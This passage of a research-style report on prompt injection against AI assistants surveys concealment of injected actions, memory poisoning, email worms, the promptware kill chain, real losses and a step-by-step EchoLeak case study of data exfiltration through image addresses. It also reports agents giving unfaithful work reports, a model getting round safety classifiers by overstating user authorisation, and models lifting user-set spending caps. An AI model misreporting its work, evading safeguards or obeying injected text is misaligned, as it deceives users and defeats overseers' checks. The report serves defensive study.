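| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.7% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2.1% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5. Gemini took the action nearly eight times as often, and when it did, its answer passed a little more than twice as often. Most of the gap comes from how often each model took the action.

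A model that obeys fewer injections isn't necessarily more likely to tell the user about the ones it does obey. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack overall than the older Nova 1 Premier, but once it had taken the injected action, its answers passed more often, 37.8% of the time compared with 33.2%.

Opus 4.5 did not necessarily warn the user in the other 76% of cases. In a scenario that required a false explanation, an answer could fail just because the model mentioned the action neutrally. A language model also scored the answers, so the figures don't measure what a busy person would have noticed.

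Selective submission could bias the figures in the opposite direction. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and unsubmitted attempts counted as failures. If they held back attempts in which the agent took the action but revealed it in the answer, the agents took the action more often than the table suggests, and a smaller share of those cases were silent.

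### Silence on request and silence from summarising

Participants had good reason to ask the model not to mention the attack, because an attack that showed in the answer usually earned them nothing. But a model can also leave an injected action out of its answer without being asked. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that after successful injections, some final answers reported the injected action and others left it out.

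An agent's final answer is a summary that leaves out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents, which contained 355,942 tool calls, or about 61 per session. The agent's report mentioned about one action in eleven, or five or six per session. Someone who read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log.

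An injected action may have a better than one-in-eleven chance of appearing in the report, since agents presumably mention sending an email more readily than opening a file. But a short report is not a warning sign, because sessions that later needed human correction had reports just as incomplete as the others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to describe the plan instead of what it had done. If the same happens when an injection causes the departure, the user will get the least reliable reports when the injection has changed the agent's behavior most.

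Agents also make false statements about their work when no attacker is involved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changed some code to fix a database error and assured the user that the necessary tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The study starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, so the cases are reliable but leave out every false report that nobody questioned.

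How a developer can address the problem depends on why the model's answer leaves out the action. If an email asks the model to hide something from the user, the model can learn to report that request as suspicious, since few legitimate emails contain one. If the action is missing because the model wrote a short summary, there is no such request to find. The software could instead list consequential actions below every answer, taking them directly from the tool calls. The office worker would then see "1 email sent" and the recipient's address under the summary, however the model had worded it.

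### What the user notices

The last safeguard is the person reading the answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Each of 36 participants completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained an error that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

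Participants left the error in place in 43 of the 71 tasks that had a silent error and a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed the error as when they fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

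Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, while their confidence hardly changed.

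These were programming errors rather than prompt injections, so the comparison with the inbox is imperfect. The participants had the full requirements and the code, and knew it was their job to check the code, while the office worker has only a summary. But an email to an unknown address is much easier to recognise as wrong than a subtle bug, if the worker sees it.

Many assistants let users look through the history of tool calls. This would work well for the inbox, because the history would contain only a handful of entries and one of them would be an outgoing email. But when an agent has made hundreds of tool calls, Dziemian and colleagues consider the history too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They make the same point about the model's written reasoning, which companies often don't show in full. Users also have little reason to open the history after an answer that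 looks right.

People can do better when they have less to read. *VerificAgent* (2025) tested 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in the file where an agent stores what it has learned. Two automated filters missed 13 of them, and human reviewers caught all 13. The reviewers read short rules in plain language and routinely looked for bad ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that human review can work if the software gives people a few clear items to approve.

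### Attacks that make noise

Sometimes the model does reveal the injection. In the competition, answers scored lowest for concealment when the model identified the injected text, refused to follow it or warned the user about the source. Answers that only hinted at something odd while the model carried out the action scored in the middle. A model can also point out an injection and obey it anyway, as the web survey's summarising test showed, in which case the user learns of the attack only after the assistant has acted.

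A model that resists an attack may not mention it either. In another scenario, a user asked an agent to buy a particular coffee on Amazon, and injected text on the product page tried to make it choose a larger pack. The agent bought the coffee the user had asked for but didn't report the injected text, so the user never learned of the attack. A user who sees a normal answer therefore can't tell from it whether the assistant was hijacked, ignored an attack, or never encountered one.

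An attack also becomes noticeable when it disrupts the user's own task, for example if the assistant never delivers the summary. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed. Their extra vigilance after such a failure seems to have faded quickly. When the next task contained a silent error, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

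The third possible warning sign is a blocked action. *Blocking at the Boundary* studies reviews done just before a message or tool call goes out, when its details are fixed but it has not yet had any effect. The reviewer can be a purpose-built detector or the user. If the reviewer stops the invoice, the tool call returns an error to the agent. Unless the software also shows the error to the worker, the agent may treat it as just another obstacle. In its internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved.

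## How the changed behaviour causes damage

The assistant has sent the office worker's invoice to the stranger, who still has to use it to write a convincing request for payment before anyone loses money. Other attacks cause harm as soon as the tool call runs, for instance by deleting a file. Either way, the assistant's permissions limit how much damage the attack can do.

### How permissions set the ceiling

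With the same paragraph from the stranger and the same mistake by the model, the damage depends on what the assistant is permitted to do. If it can only read mail, it can find the invoice but not deliver it. If it can also send mail, the stranger gets one invoice. With access to the accounting system, it could send a year's worth of invoices, and with authority to approve payments, it could pay the stranger directly.

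OWASP calls this problem "excessive agency" and attributes it to too many functions, overly broad permissions and too much autonomy. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

A prompt injection would be more dangerous if the user had let the assistant act without asking. The same setting made a different kind of attack more serious in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, Manifold rated this flaw as high severity by default, but as critical if the assistant could act without asking.

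### The three conditions for data theft

Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is vulnerable to exfiltration when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The inbox assistant meets all three conditions because it has access to the worker's mailbox, reads the stranger's email and can use the sending tool.

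An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant can access private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and has a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft.

The outward channel is the easiest to overlook. Willison counts any web request as one, including a request that only loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. An assistant without a tool for sending data may therefore still be able to leak it, as EchoLeak showed.

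A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI agents. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could also read private code and publish proposed changes. Users can also create this combination by adding tools from several suppliers, which is easy with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

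Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such theft between 2023 and 2025. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This stops the theft but leaves the model as easy to hijack as before. Suppliers also can't close a channel that a user opens by adding another company's tool.

### Harms that remain when data cannot leave

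Removing an assistant's access to private data or its ability to send data out does little to prevent harms other than data theft. Blocking all untrusted content would stop every indirect injection, but an email assistant that can't read mail from outsiders would be of little use.

| Harm | What makes it possible | A limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | Authority to pay, trade or place orders | A spending cap and a list of approved recipients |
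| Altered records or code | Permission to write or delete | Read-only access |
| Misleading advice | A user who relies on the answer | Checking the answer against a trusted source |
| Physical effect | Control of a connected device | No device control during unrelated tasks |

An unauthorised payment goes through a service that the user connected on purpose, so a rule against contacting unknown websites may not stop it. In Zscaler's sandbox, for example, the agents that paid the fake library site used a payment tool they were supposed to have.

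An attacker who can change records or code can cause damage without receiving anything. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) surveys 36 attacks and demonstrations, including one from 2024 in which injected text altered a database table. In another, from August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that injected text could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, add a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) that would pass human code review. The damage would fall on whoever later ran the software.

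An injection can make an assistant give misleading advice without any tool call. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, describes white-on-white text in a US court filing, which is evidence of an attempt to influence AI readers but not evidence that a litigant was harmed. OWASP reports that misinformation is among the top risks by number of incidents, but that category includes models' own mistakes, so it does not show how often injection is the cause.

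Physical effects have so far come from demonstrations. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, researchers put injected text in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter article with the same title as the survey, reports that the victim only asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings. The assistant then opened the video-calling app Zoom and covertly streamed video of the victim. Brodt and colleagues add that the same research covered smart-home equipment such as windows, lights and heating. An assistant without access to those devices could have obeyed the same text without any physical effect.

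### Persistence in documents and in memory

Persistence means that injected text survives beyond one session. Brodt and colleagues distinguish between text that stays in a document, email or calendar entry until the software retrieves it, and text that the assistant has saved to its own long-term memory. ChatGPT and Gemini both have such a memory, which stores a user's preferences between conversations. Text saved there can enter every later session, whatever the user asks about.

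A simple calculation shows why memory is the more valuable target. Let r be the chance that the text enters the context window in a given session, and p the chance that the model then obeys it. The formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance that the model obeys at least once in n sessions:

1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ.

If the model obeys the injected text in 1% of the sessions in which it reads it (p = 1%), and the software retrieves the document containing that text in 5% of sessions (r = 5%), the chance that the attack works at least once in 100 sessions is about 5%. Text in memory is loaded in every session (r = 1), which raises the chance to about 63%. Real results would probably be lower, as they were in the tests of repeated attacks. Brodt and colleagues write that memory "guarantees" reactivation, but the model may still not obey the text each time it is loaded.

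The saved text may look like a fact rather than an instruction. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model that Forcepoint published in August 2026. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page presents a company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company. By then the web page is no longer in the context window, and the recommendation appears to come from the assistant's own knowledge of the user's arrangements.

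This scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar. The best-known measurements come from MINJA, an attack presented at a research conference in 2025. It needed only ordinary queries to the agent, not access to the memory store. On GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, it planted its records more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. According to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle medical records, those tests took place under idealised conditions. The three models are also old and fairly small, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

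Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. A payment instruction or a previously unknown company would raise the score. If a new memory contradicted an old one, for example about who the official travel provider is, the software would hold the new memory until the user chose between them. This check would help in the travel example only if the real provider was already in memory. Users can also read through their saved memories, though TechRadar doubts that many will.

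An injection that persists can also let the attacker change the instructions later. In a demonstration against ChatGPT in October 2024, a planted memory made the assistant repeatedly check a page the attacker controlled for new commands.

### Spread between users and systems

Injected text can spread when an assistant writes something that another assistant will read. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm for email assistants. A worm is a program or text that copies itself from one victim to the next. Injected text in an incoming email made the assistant copy that text, along with private data, into replies it drafted. Once the user sent the replies, the recipients' assistants could do the same.

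Whether such a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new assistants each compromised one reaches. If it sends copies to k people, and a share q of them have an assistant that reads the text and obeys it, the average number of new victims is

R = kq.

With 50 recipients and q = 1%, R is 0.5. One compromised inbox leads on average to one more in total (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on), and the outbreak dies out. At q = 4%, R is 2 and the number of new victims doubles at each step until suitable inboxes run out. A small drop in how often models obey can therefore end an outbreak. But a message from a colleague's real account is more likely to get past spam filters than one from a stranger.

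An attack can also spread from one kind of system to another. Brodt and colleagues give the example of AgentHopper, a demonstration from December 2025 in which injected text passed between coding assistants through shared code repositories. In another demonstration, IdentityMesh, an instruction in a GitHub issue led an AI browser to private email in Gmail. The attacker could write only to GitHub, but the browser also had access to Gmail.

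### The promptware kill chain

A "kill chain", a term computer security borrowed from the military, breaks an attack into steps so that defenders can look for a place to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to what they call promptware, prompts that behave like malicious software. They propose seven stages and classify 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below is a count of the entries in their table of attacks.

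| Stage | Meaning | Attacks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The attack gets around a restriction, for instance by jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out which tools and data it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions later | 2 |
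| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attack produces the result the attacker wants | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks have grown to include more stages. In 2023 none had more than three, while by 2024 some had five. No attack has covered six or seven stages.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
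|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract, but at least 15 in its introduction. Counting the rows in its table gives 22, of which 13 have four stages and nine have five. Fifteen of the 22 date from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction's figure probably covers only that period.

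The trend is less certain than it looks from the counts. Brodt and colleagues chose the 36 attacks for their prominence rather than sampling them, and only three are from 2023. The results also depend on how they classified each attack. They count an injected email waiting in a mailbox as persistent, but not the poisoned web pages of 2023, which an assistant could also have retrieved more than once. They record no lateral movement for the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, although that paper already described injected text that spreads by email. Assistants gained memory and more tools during these years, so some of the increase is likely real, but part of it probably comes from the classification.

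A more basic objection is that an attack doesn't need every stage or a fixed order. Brodt and colleagues concede that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. They also acknowledge that injected text needs no jailbreak if it contains a request the model would follow anyway, as the stranger's paragraph does. If the stages formed a real chain, blocking any one of them would stop the attack, but deleting the assistant's memory or blocking its contact with other agents would not have kept the invoice from leaving.

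McHugh's component model, published in August 2026, describes the parts of an attack instead of its progress. Five parts belong to the injected text:

- the carrier, or innocent-looking content around the instruction;
- the concealment;
- the context-break, which is meant to make the model read what follows as a new instruction;
- the privilege escalation;
- the payload, which is the instruction itself.

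The other two describe how the text gets in and how results get back to the attacker. An attack may have no return channel, for example if it instructs the assistant to delete files. McHugh records persistence separately because the same text may or may not remain after the session ends.

McHugh also distinguishes two kinds of privilege escalation. An attack may overcome the model's training to refuse something, or it may misuse permissions the assistant already has. The inbox attack is the second kind, so tighter permissions might help, but a better jailbreak filter would not. McHugh's classification is less useful than the kill chain for showing how one event leads to another.

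Neither has become a standard. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) lists kill-chain stages among more than a dozen incompatible ways of classifying these attacks and adds its own, based on how the attacker constructs the text. In that scheme, memory poisoning is a familiar attack delivered through a new channel.

### Confirmed losses in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers. The clearest exception is Freysa, an AI agent that gave up about $47,000 in cryptocurrency in November 2024, but the money was the prize in a public game in which players paid to try to talk the agent into releasing it.

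Some well-known examples of damage are weaker than they sound. Schneier and colleagues mention agents that attackers manipulated into selling cars for a dollar, but according to the title of the article that Brodt and colleagues cite, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot only "tried to" sell one. Brodt and colleagues also cite the trading agent AIXBT's loss of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency in March 2025. One of their own references attributes that loss to a hacker with unauthorised "dashboard access", which would make it an ordinary break-in, so it is not a confirmed loss from prompt injection.

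A better-documented loss followed on 4 May 2026, when Bankrbot, an automated X account that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, transferred 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, X's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values them at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. Someone had posted a message that led Grok to write a public reply containing a payment command, which Bankrbot treated as an order. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user had reportedly first sent the wallet a membership token, and CryptoSlate's review indicates that this token gave the wallet broader permission to make transfers.

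An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of chain, but its developers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave about $31,000 to $40,000 outstanding. The recovery depended on negotiation because nothing in the system could reverse the transfer. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classes the case as realised harm to property.

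The other well-documented case had more victims but less damage. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had set up a Claude-based assistant that sorted incoming bug reports on GitHub and could run commands. Anyone could file a report. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline traces the theft of a publishing credential to this setup. On 17 February 2026 someone used the credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours.

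LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a figure of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download a package more than once. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, lists Cline, its users and software developers among those harmed. Someone with the same access could have delivered malicious software to all of them.

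Cline had limited the assistant's permissions. The job that sorted bug reports had no access to the publishing credentials (Willison, 2026), but it shared temporary storage with the job that built new releases, which did have access. An attacker who controlled the first job could plant files for the second to use, and could therefore do much more damage than the assistant's own permissions suggested.

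Prompt injection also played some part in a series of break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in March 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, reports that a group known as TeamPCP stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services, using techniques that included prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners. The report does not separate what the group gained through injection from what it gained by other means.

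Confirmed losses are thus few compared with the number of demonstrations. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make its top ten if it ranked risks by incidents alone, but practitioners have put it first. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent them. The low count could also mean that criminals still find other methods easier. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) observes that the most pressing problems with AI are rarely novel, AI-specific attacks. Companies also have little reason to publish a loss that outsiders haven't noticed, and some may not know they have had one, so public records can't show which explanation matters more.

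### Limiting permissions and outbound traffic

OWASP advises developers to assume that injected text will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. This means giving an agent fewer tools, each with fewer functions and narrower permissions. Cline removed its bug-sorting assistant and decided that any replacement would have read-only access and be unable to run commands. It also stopped using shared storage in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its permanent npm publishing tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific build.

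Limits on payments can work the same way. CryptoSlate recommends separate modes for reading and spending, a spending cap for each session, and a list of approved recipients. Any one of these might have stopped or reduced the Bankrbot transfer. Bankr already offered read-only access and recipient lists, but they did not protect that wallet.

The agent must not be able to change its own limits. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports on tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed policies set by the user and lifted spending caps. If the model can raise a cap, an attacker who has influenced its judgement can get the cap raised. The software that executes the payment should enforce the cap, and changing the cap should require a login that the agent doesn't have.

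Outbound restrictions address data theft by limiting where the assistant can send anything, usually to an allowlist of approved destinations. However, an attacker may also be able to use an approved destination. In a test that Pogorelec describes, Mandiant's team manipulated a company's internal assistant into copying confidential code to an outside GitHub account. The company had approved GitHub because its own developers used it, and the allowlist did not distinguish between accounts. In ForcedLeak, a 2025 demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers found that a domain on the allowlist had expired and that anyone could buy it for $5. An allowlist therefore needs regular review, and it should specify accounts as well as websites when a service hosts both the company's accounts and those of outsiders.

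Brodt and colleagues reviewed about twenty types of defence and concluded that every type offering strong prevention significantly reduced usability. They found much less work on stopping spread and remote control than on keeping injected text out or making models resist it, and they found no defence against reconnaissance.

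## EchoLeak followed from email to data loss

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could obtain a company's confidential data by sending one of its employees a single email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The security company Aim Security found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

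*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later case study written at George Washington University. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so anything they add to Ravia's account is informed reconstruction.

### The email and the question

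Only employees could use Copilot, but it read their mailboxes, and anyone could send them email. Ravia reports that the attack worked from any sender's address. The message looked like ordinary business mail. Reddy and Gujral assume it carried no malicious attachment that a spam filter might have caught.

The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. To answer, Copilot searched the employee's email, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages. Aim's email covered many topics so that Copilot would be more likely to select it. But the researchers did not know how Copilot's retrieval system worked, and Ravia gives no figure for how often it selected their email.

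In both detailed accounts, the user's question to Copilot triggers the retrieval of the email. News coverage was less clear about this step. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning email in the background and then acting on the message, as if the attack could start by itself. The attack was zero-click because asking Copilot a question is normal use, but an employee who never used Copilot would have been safe.

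### From internal data to an outside server

When the model ran, its context window contained both the outsider's email and the company's material. Instructions in the email made the model pick out sensitive information from the rest of the context window. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the window, including the chat history, files that Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. That is less than everything the employee had permission to open. The employee's question partly determined what the attacker received, because Copilot had loaded the material to answer it.

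Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a commentary on Ravia's post, Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term. Copilot met the same three conditions for data theft as a dozen products before it.

In the inbox example, the invoice left through a tool for sending mail, but Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out. Instead, the model wrote the data into a web address and put that address in its answer as the location of an image. Chat windows load images automatically, so displaying the answer also sent a request containing the data to a Microsoft service, which contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft had filters against injected instructions, outside links and images from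 unapproved sites, but they failed one after another.

The researchers' first version worked only if the employee clicked a link in Copilot's answer, and another worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website. This final version required neither action.

### What the user, the administrator and Microsoft could have seen

Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral describe what Copilot's logs recorded, so the table shows what each party or its systems handled, which is the most that party could have noticed.

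| Step | User | Company's administrator | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | An unread message that looks like business mail | A delivered message from an outside sender | The full text, which its classifier lets through |
| Copilot retrieves it | Only their own question | At most, a sign that the employee used Copilot | The complete prompt, with the email and internal files side by side |
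| The model draws on internal data | Nothing | At most, access to files the employee may read | The model's output |
| The answer contains the address | An answer with what looks like a broken image | Nothing unusual | The answer, including the address |
| The software loads the address | Nothing more | At most, traffic to a Microsoft service | A request from its own service to an outside server |

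The employee's only clue was the image. Reddy and Gujral write that it would have looked like a broken picture or link, which few people would report. Copilot can cite the sources for an answer, but the injected text made it leave out the email, so an employee who wondered about the image would have had no citation leading to the message that caused it.

To detect the attack, an administrator would have had to connect several ordinary events. Employees receive email from strangers, ask Copilot about their files and exchange data with Microsoft's servers all day. Only Microsoft handled the email, the prompt, the answer and the outgoing request, so in principle it could have noticed that a web address in an answer contained text from a company's files and led to a server unrelated to that company.

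### Which single change would have broken the sequence

A classifier that recognised the email as an attack when it arrived would have kept it from the model. Ravia considers such a classifier hard to build because good collections of realistic injections are scarce.

Copilot could have kept outside email apart from internal files at retrieval. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources by trust and drawing each answer from only one level, with internal sources as the default. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The rule would be inconvenient for an employee who wanted to compare a supplier's offer with the company's budget, because the answer would need both kinds of source.

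Aim's statements conflict on whether customers could have imposed part of this separation themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's disclosure page, *EchoLeak*, blames Copilot's default configuration and says that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's repairs introduced options of this kind. If so, both statements could be correct, because the setting would have arrived too late to prevent the attack.

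Once the email and the files were in the same context window, the attack still depended on the model following the email's instructions. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that a lasting fix would require either a new design or controls added to each application.

The last two steps were easier to block. Copilot could have removed all outside images and links from its answers, whatever their format, with little inconvenience to the employee. The chat window could instead have loaded images only from servers that couldn't forward requests to other servers. Or it could have waited for the employee to click before loading any image, so the attack would no longer have been zero-click.

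Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against the steps of the attack, though the ratings are theoretical because they ran no tests. They expect four to stop the automatic loss of data: restrictions on web addresses, strict rules about where images may come from, a controlled relay for images, and human approval before Copilot uses external content. They expect separating sources to fail at this last step, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it defeats EchoLeak by design. The statement seems right, because there is nothing to leak if the email never shares a context window with internal files.

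Ordinary software can enforce three of these changes: the ones at retrieval, in the answer and at loading. The other two rely on a classifier or the model to judge the text correctly. Of the three that software can enforce, only the change at retrieval would also have kept the outsider's email from making Copilot's answer false.

### Severity and repair

The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), and the US standards institute NIST rated it 7.5 (high). They agreed that an attacker could act over the internet without an account or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be severe. Both therefore gave it 3.9 for ease of exploitation.

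They disagreed about the impact. Microsoft recorded a slight effect on the integrity of data and judged that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component itself. NIST recorded neither. This gave impact scores of 4.7 and 3.6. The scoring system adds the two parts, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the harm crosses into another component:

NIST: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

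Both also rated the attack's complexity as low. That rating covers the conditions an attacker depends on, not the roughly three months that, according to Gruss, Aim spent learning how Copilot worked.

Gruss said the repair took about five months, which is very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new type of problem to them. It tried a first fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. For most of those months, Microsoft had a report of a working attack and customers remained exposed to it, though Reddy and Gujral call the patches "emergency" ones. Aim held back publication until the fix was complete.

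Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products "before our customers were impacted" and was adding further defences. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's advisory described the flaw as never exploited in the wild. Aim also knew of no affected customers, but thought it very likely that organisations using Copilot had been at risk.

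In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft did not explain how it had established this. It may have searched its records for suspicious requests, or it may only have meant that nobody had reported an attack. A search would be much better evidence, because an affected employee would have had little reason to report anything.

### What a researchers' demonstration cannot show

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit. "Real-world" describes the product, since the only known attackers were Aim's researchers. The researchers showed that every step could work in a widely used assistant with several defences switched on, which is stronger evidence than an attack on a purpose-built test application.

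Ravia gives no attack success rate, so we don't know how often the model would have obeyed the email or how many messages an attacker would have needed to send. The case also ends when the data reaches the researchers' server, before anyone could use it for extortion, for example. Because the researchers reported the attack themselves, nobody had to notice it, so we can't use the case to measure the detection gap, the time between the assistant following injected text and someone finding out.

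### Later Copilot disclosures in 2026

Researchers disclosed several more ways to steal data through Copilot in 2026, including two that didn't need Copilot to retrieve an outsider's email. *SearchLeak* (2026), from the data security company Varonis, describes an attack that could take emails, meeting details, login codes and company files after the user clicked one link. Microsoft published its advisory for that flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. Varonis followed in August with CoSnitch, which also used malicious links and planted text in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

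ChatMate was more similar to EchoLeak. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that gave an outside attacker a live channel into the user's chat once the user asked Copilot about it. The attacker could send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. With EchoLeak, the attacker had to write all the instructions in advance and received whatever the model selected.

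The closest repeat came from the same research team, now part of Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks on Copilot that start with an email. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes the same order of events as in EchoLeak: the email stays unopened, the user makes a legitimate request, Copilot retrieves the email, and data goes to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no exploitation.

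The data left by a different route in each attack, through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that in the image attack, the browser again loaded the image and the data again passed through a Microsoft service, this time the search engine Bing. Removing outside images from answers would have stopped EchoLeak but probably only one of these three attacks. Keeping outside email away from internal data should have stopped them all.

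## How attacks are detected, and how late

In the inbox example, the detection gap (the time until anyone notices the attack) starts when the assistant sends the invoice. A copy is in the sent mail folder from that moment, but the bookkeeper doesn't look there for weeks. If the data had left inside an image address, as in EchoLeak, checking the folder wouldn't have helped, because it would have contained nothing unusual. To shorten the gap, a company has to keep records that show the attack and make sure a person or program reads them in time.

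### What ordinary logs contain

Ordinary logs would hold a good deal about the stolen invoice, but not the connection between the stranger's paragraph and the outgoing message.

| Log | What it would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
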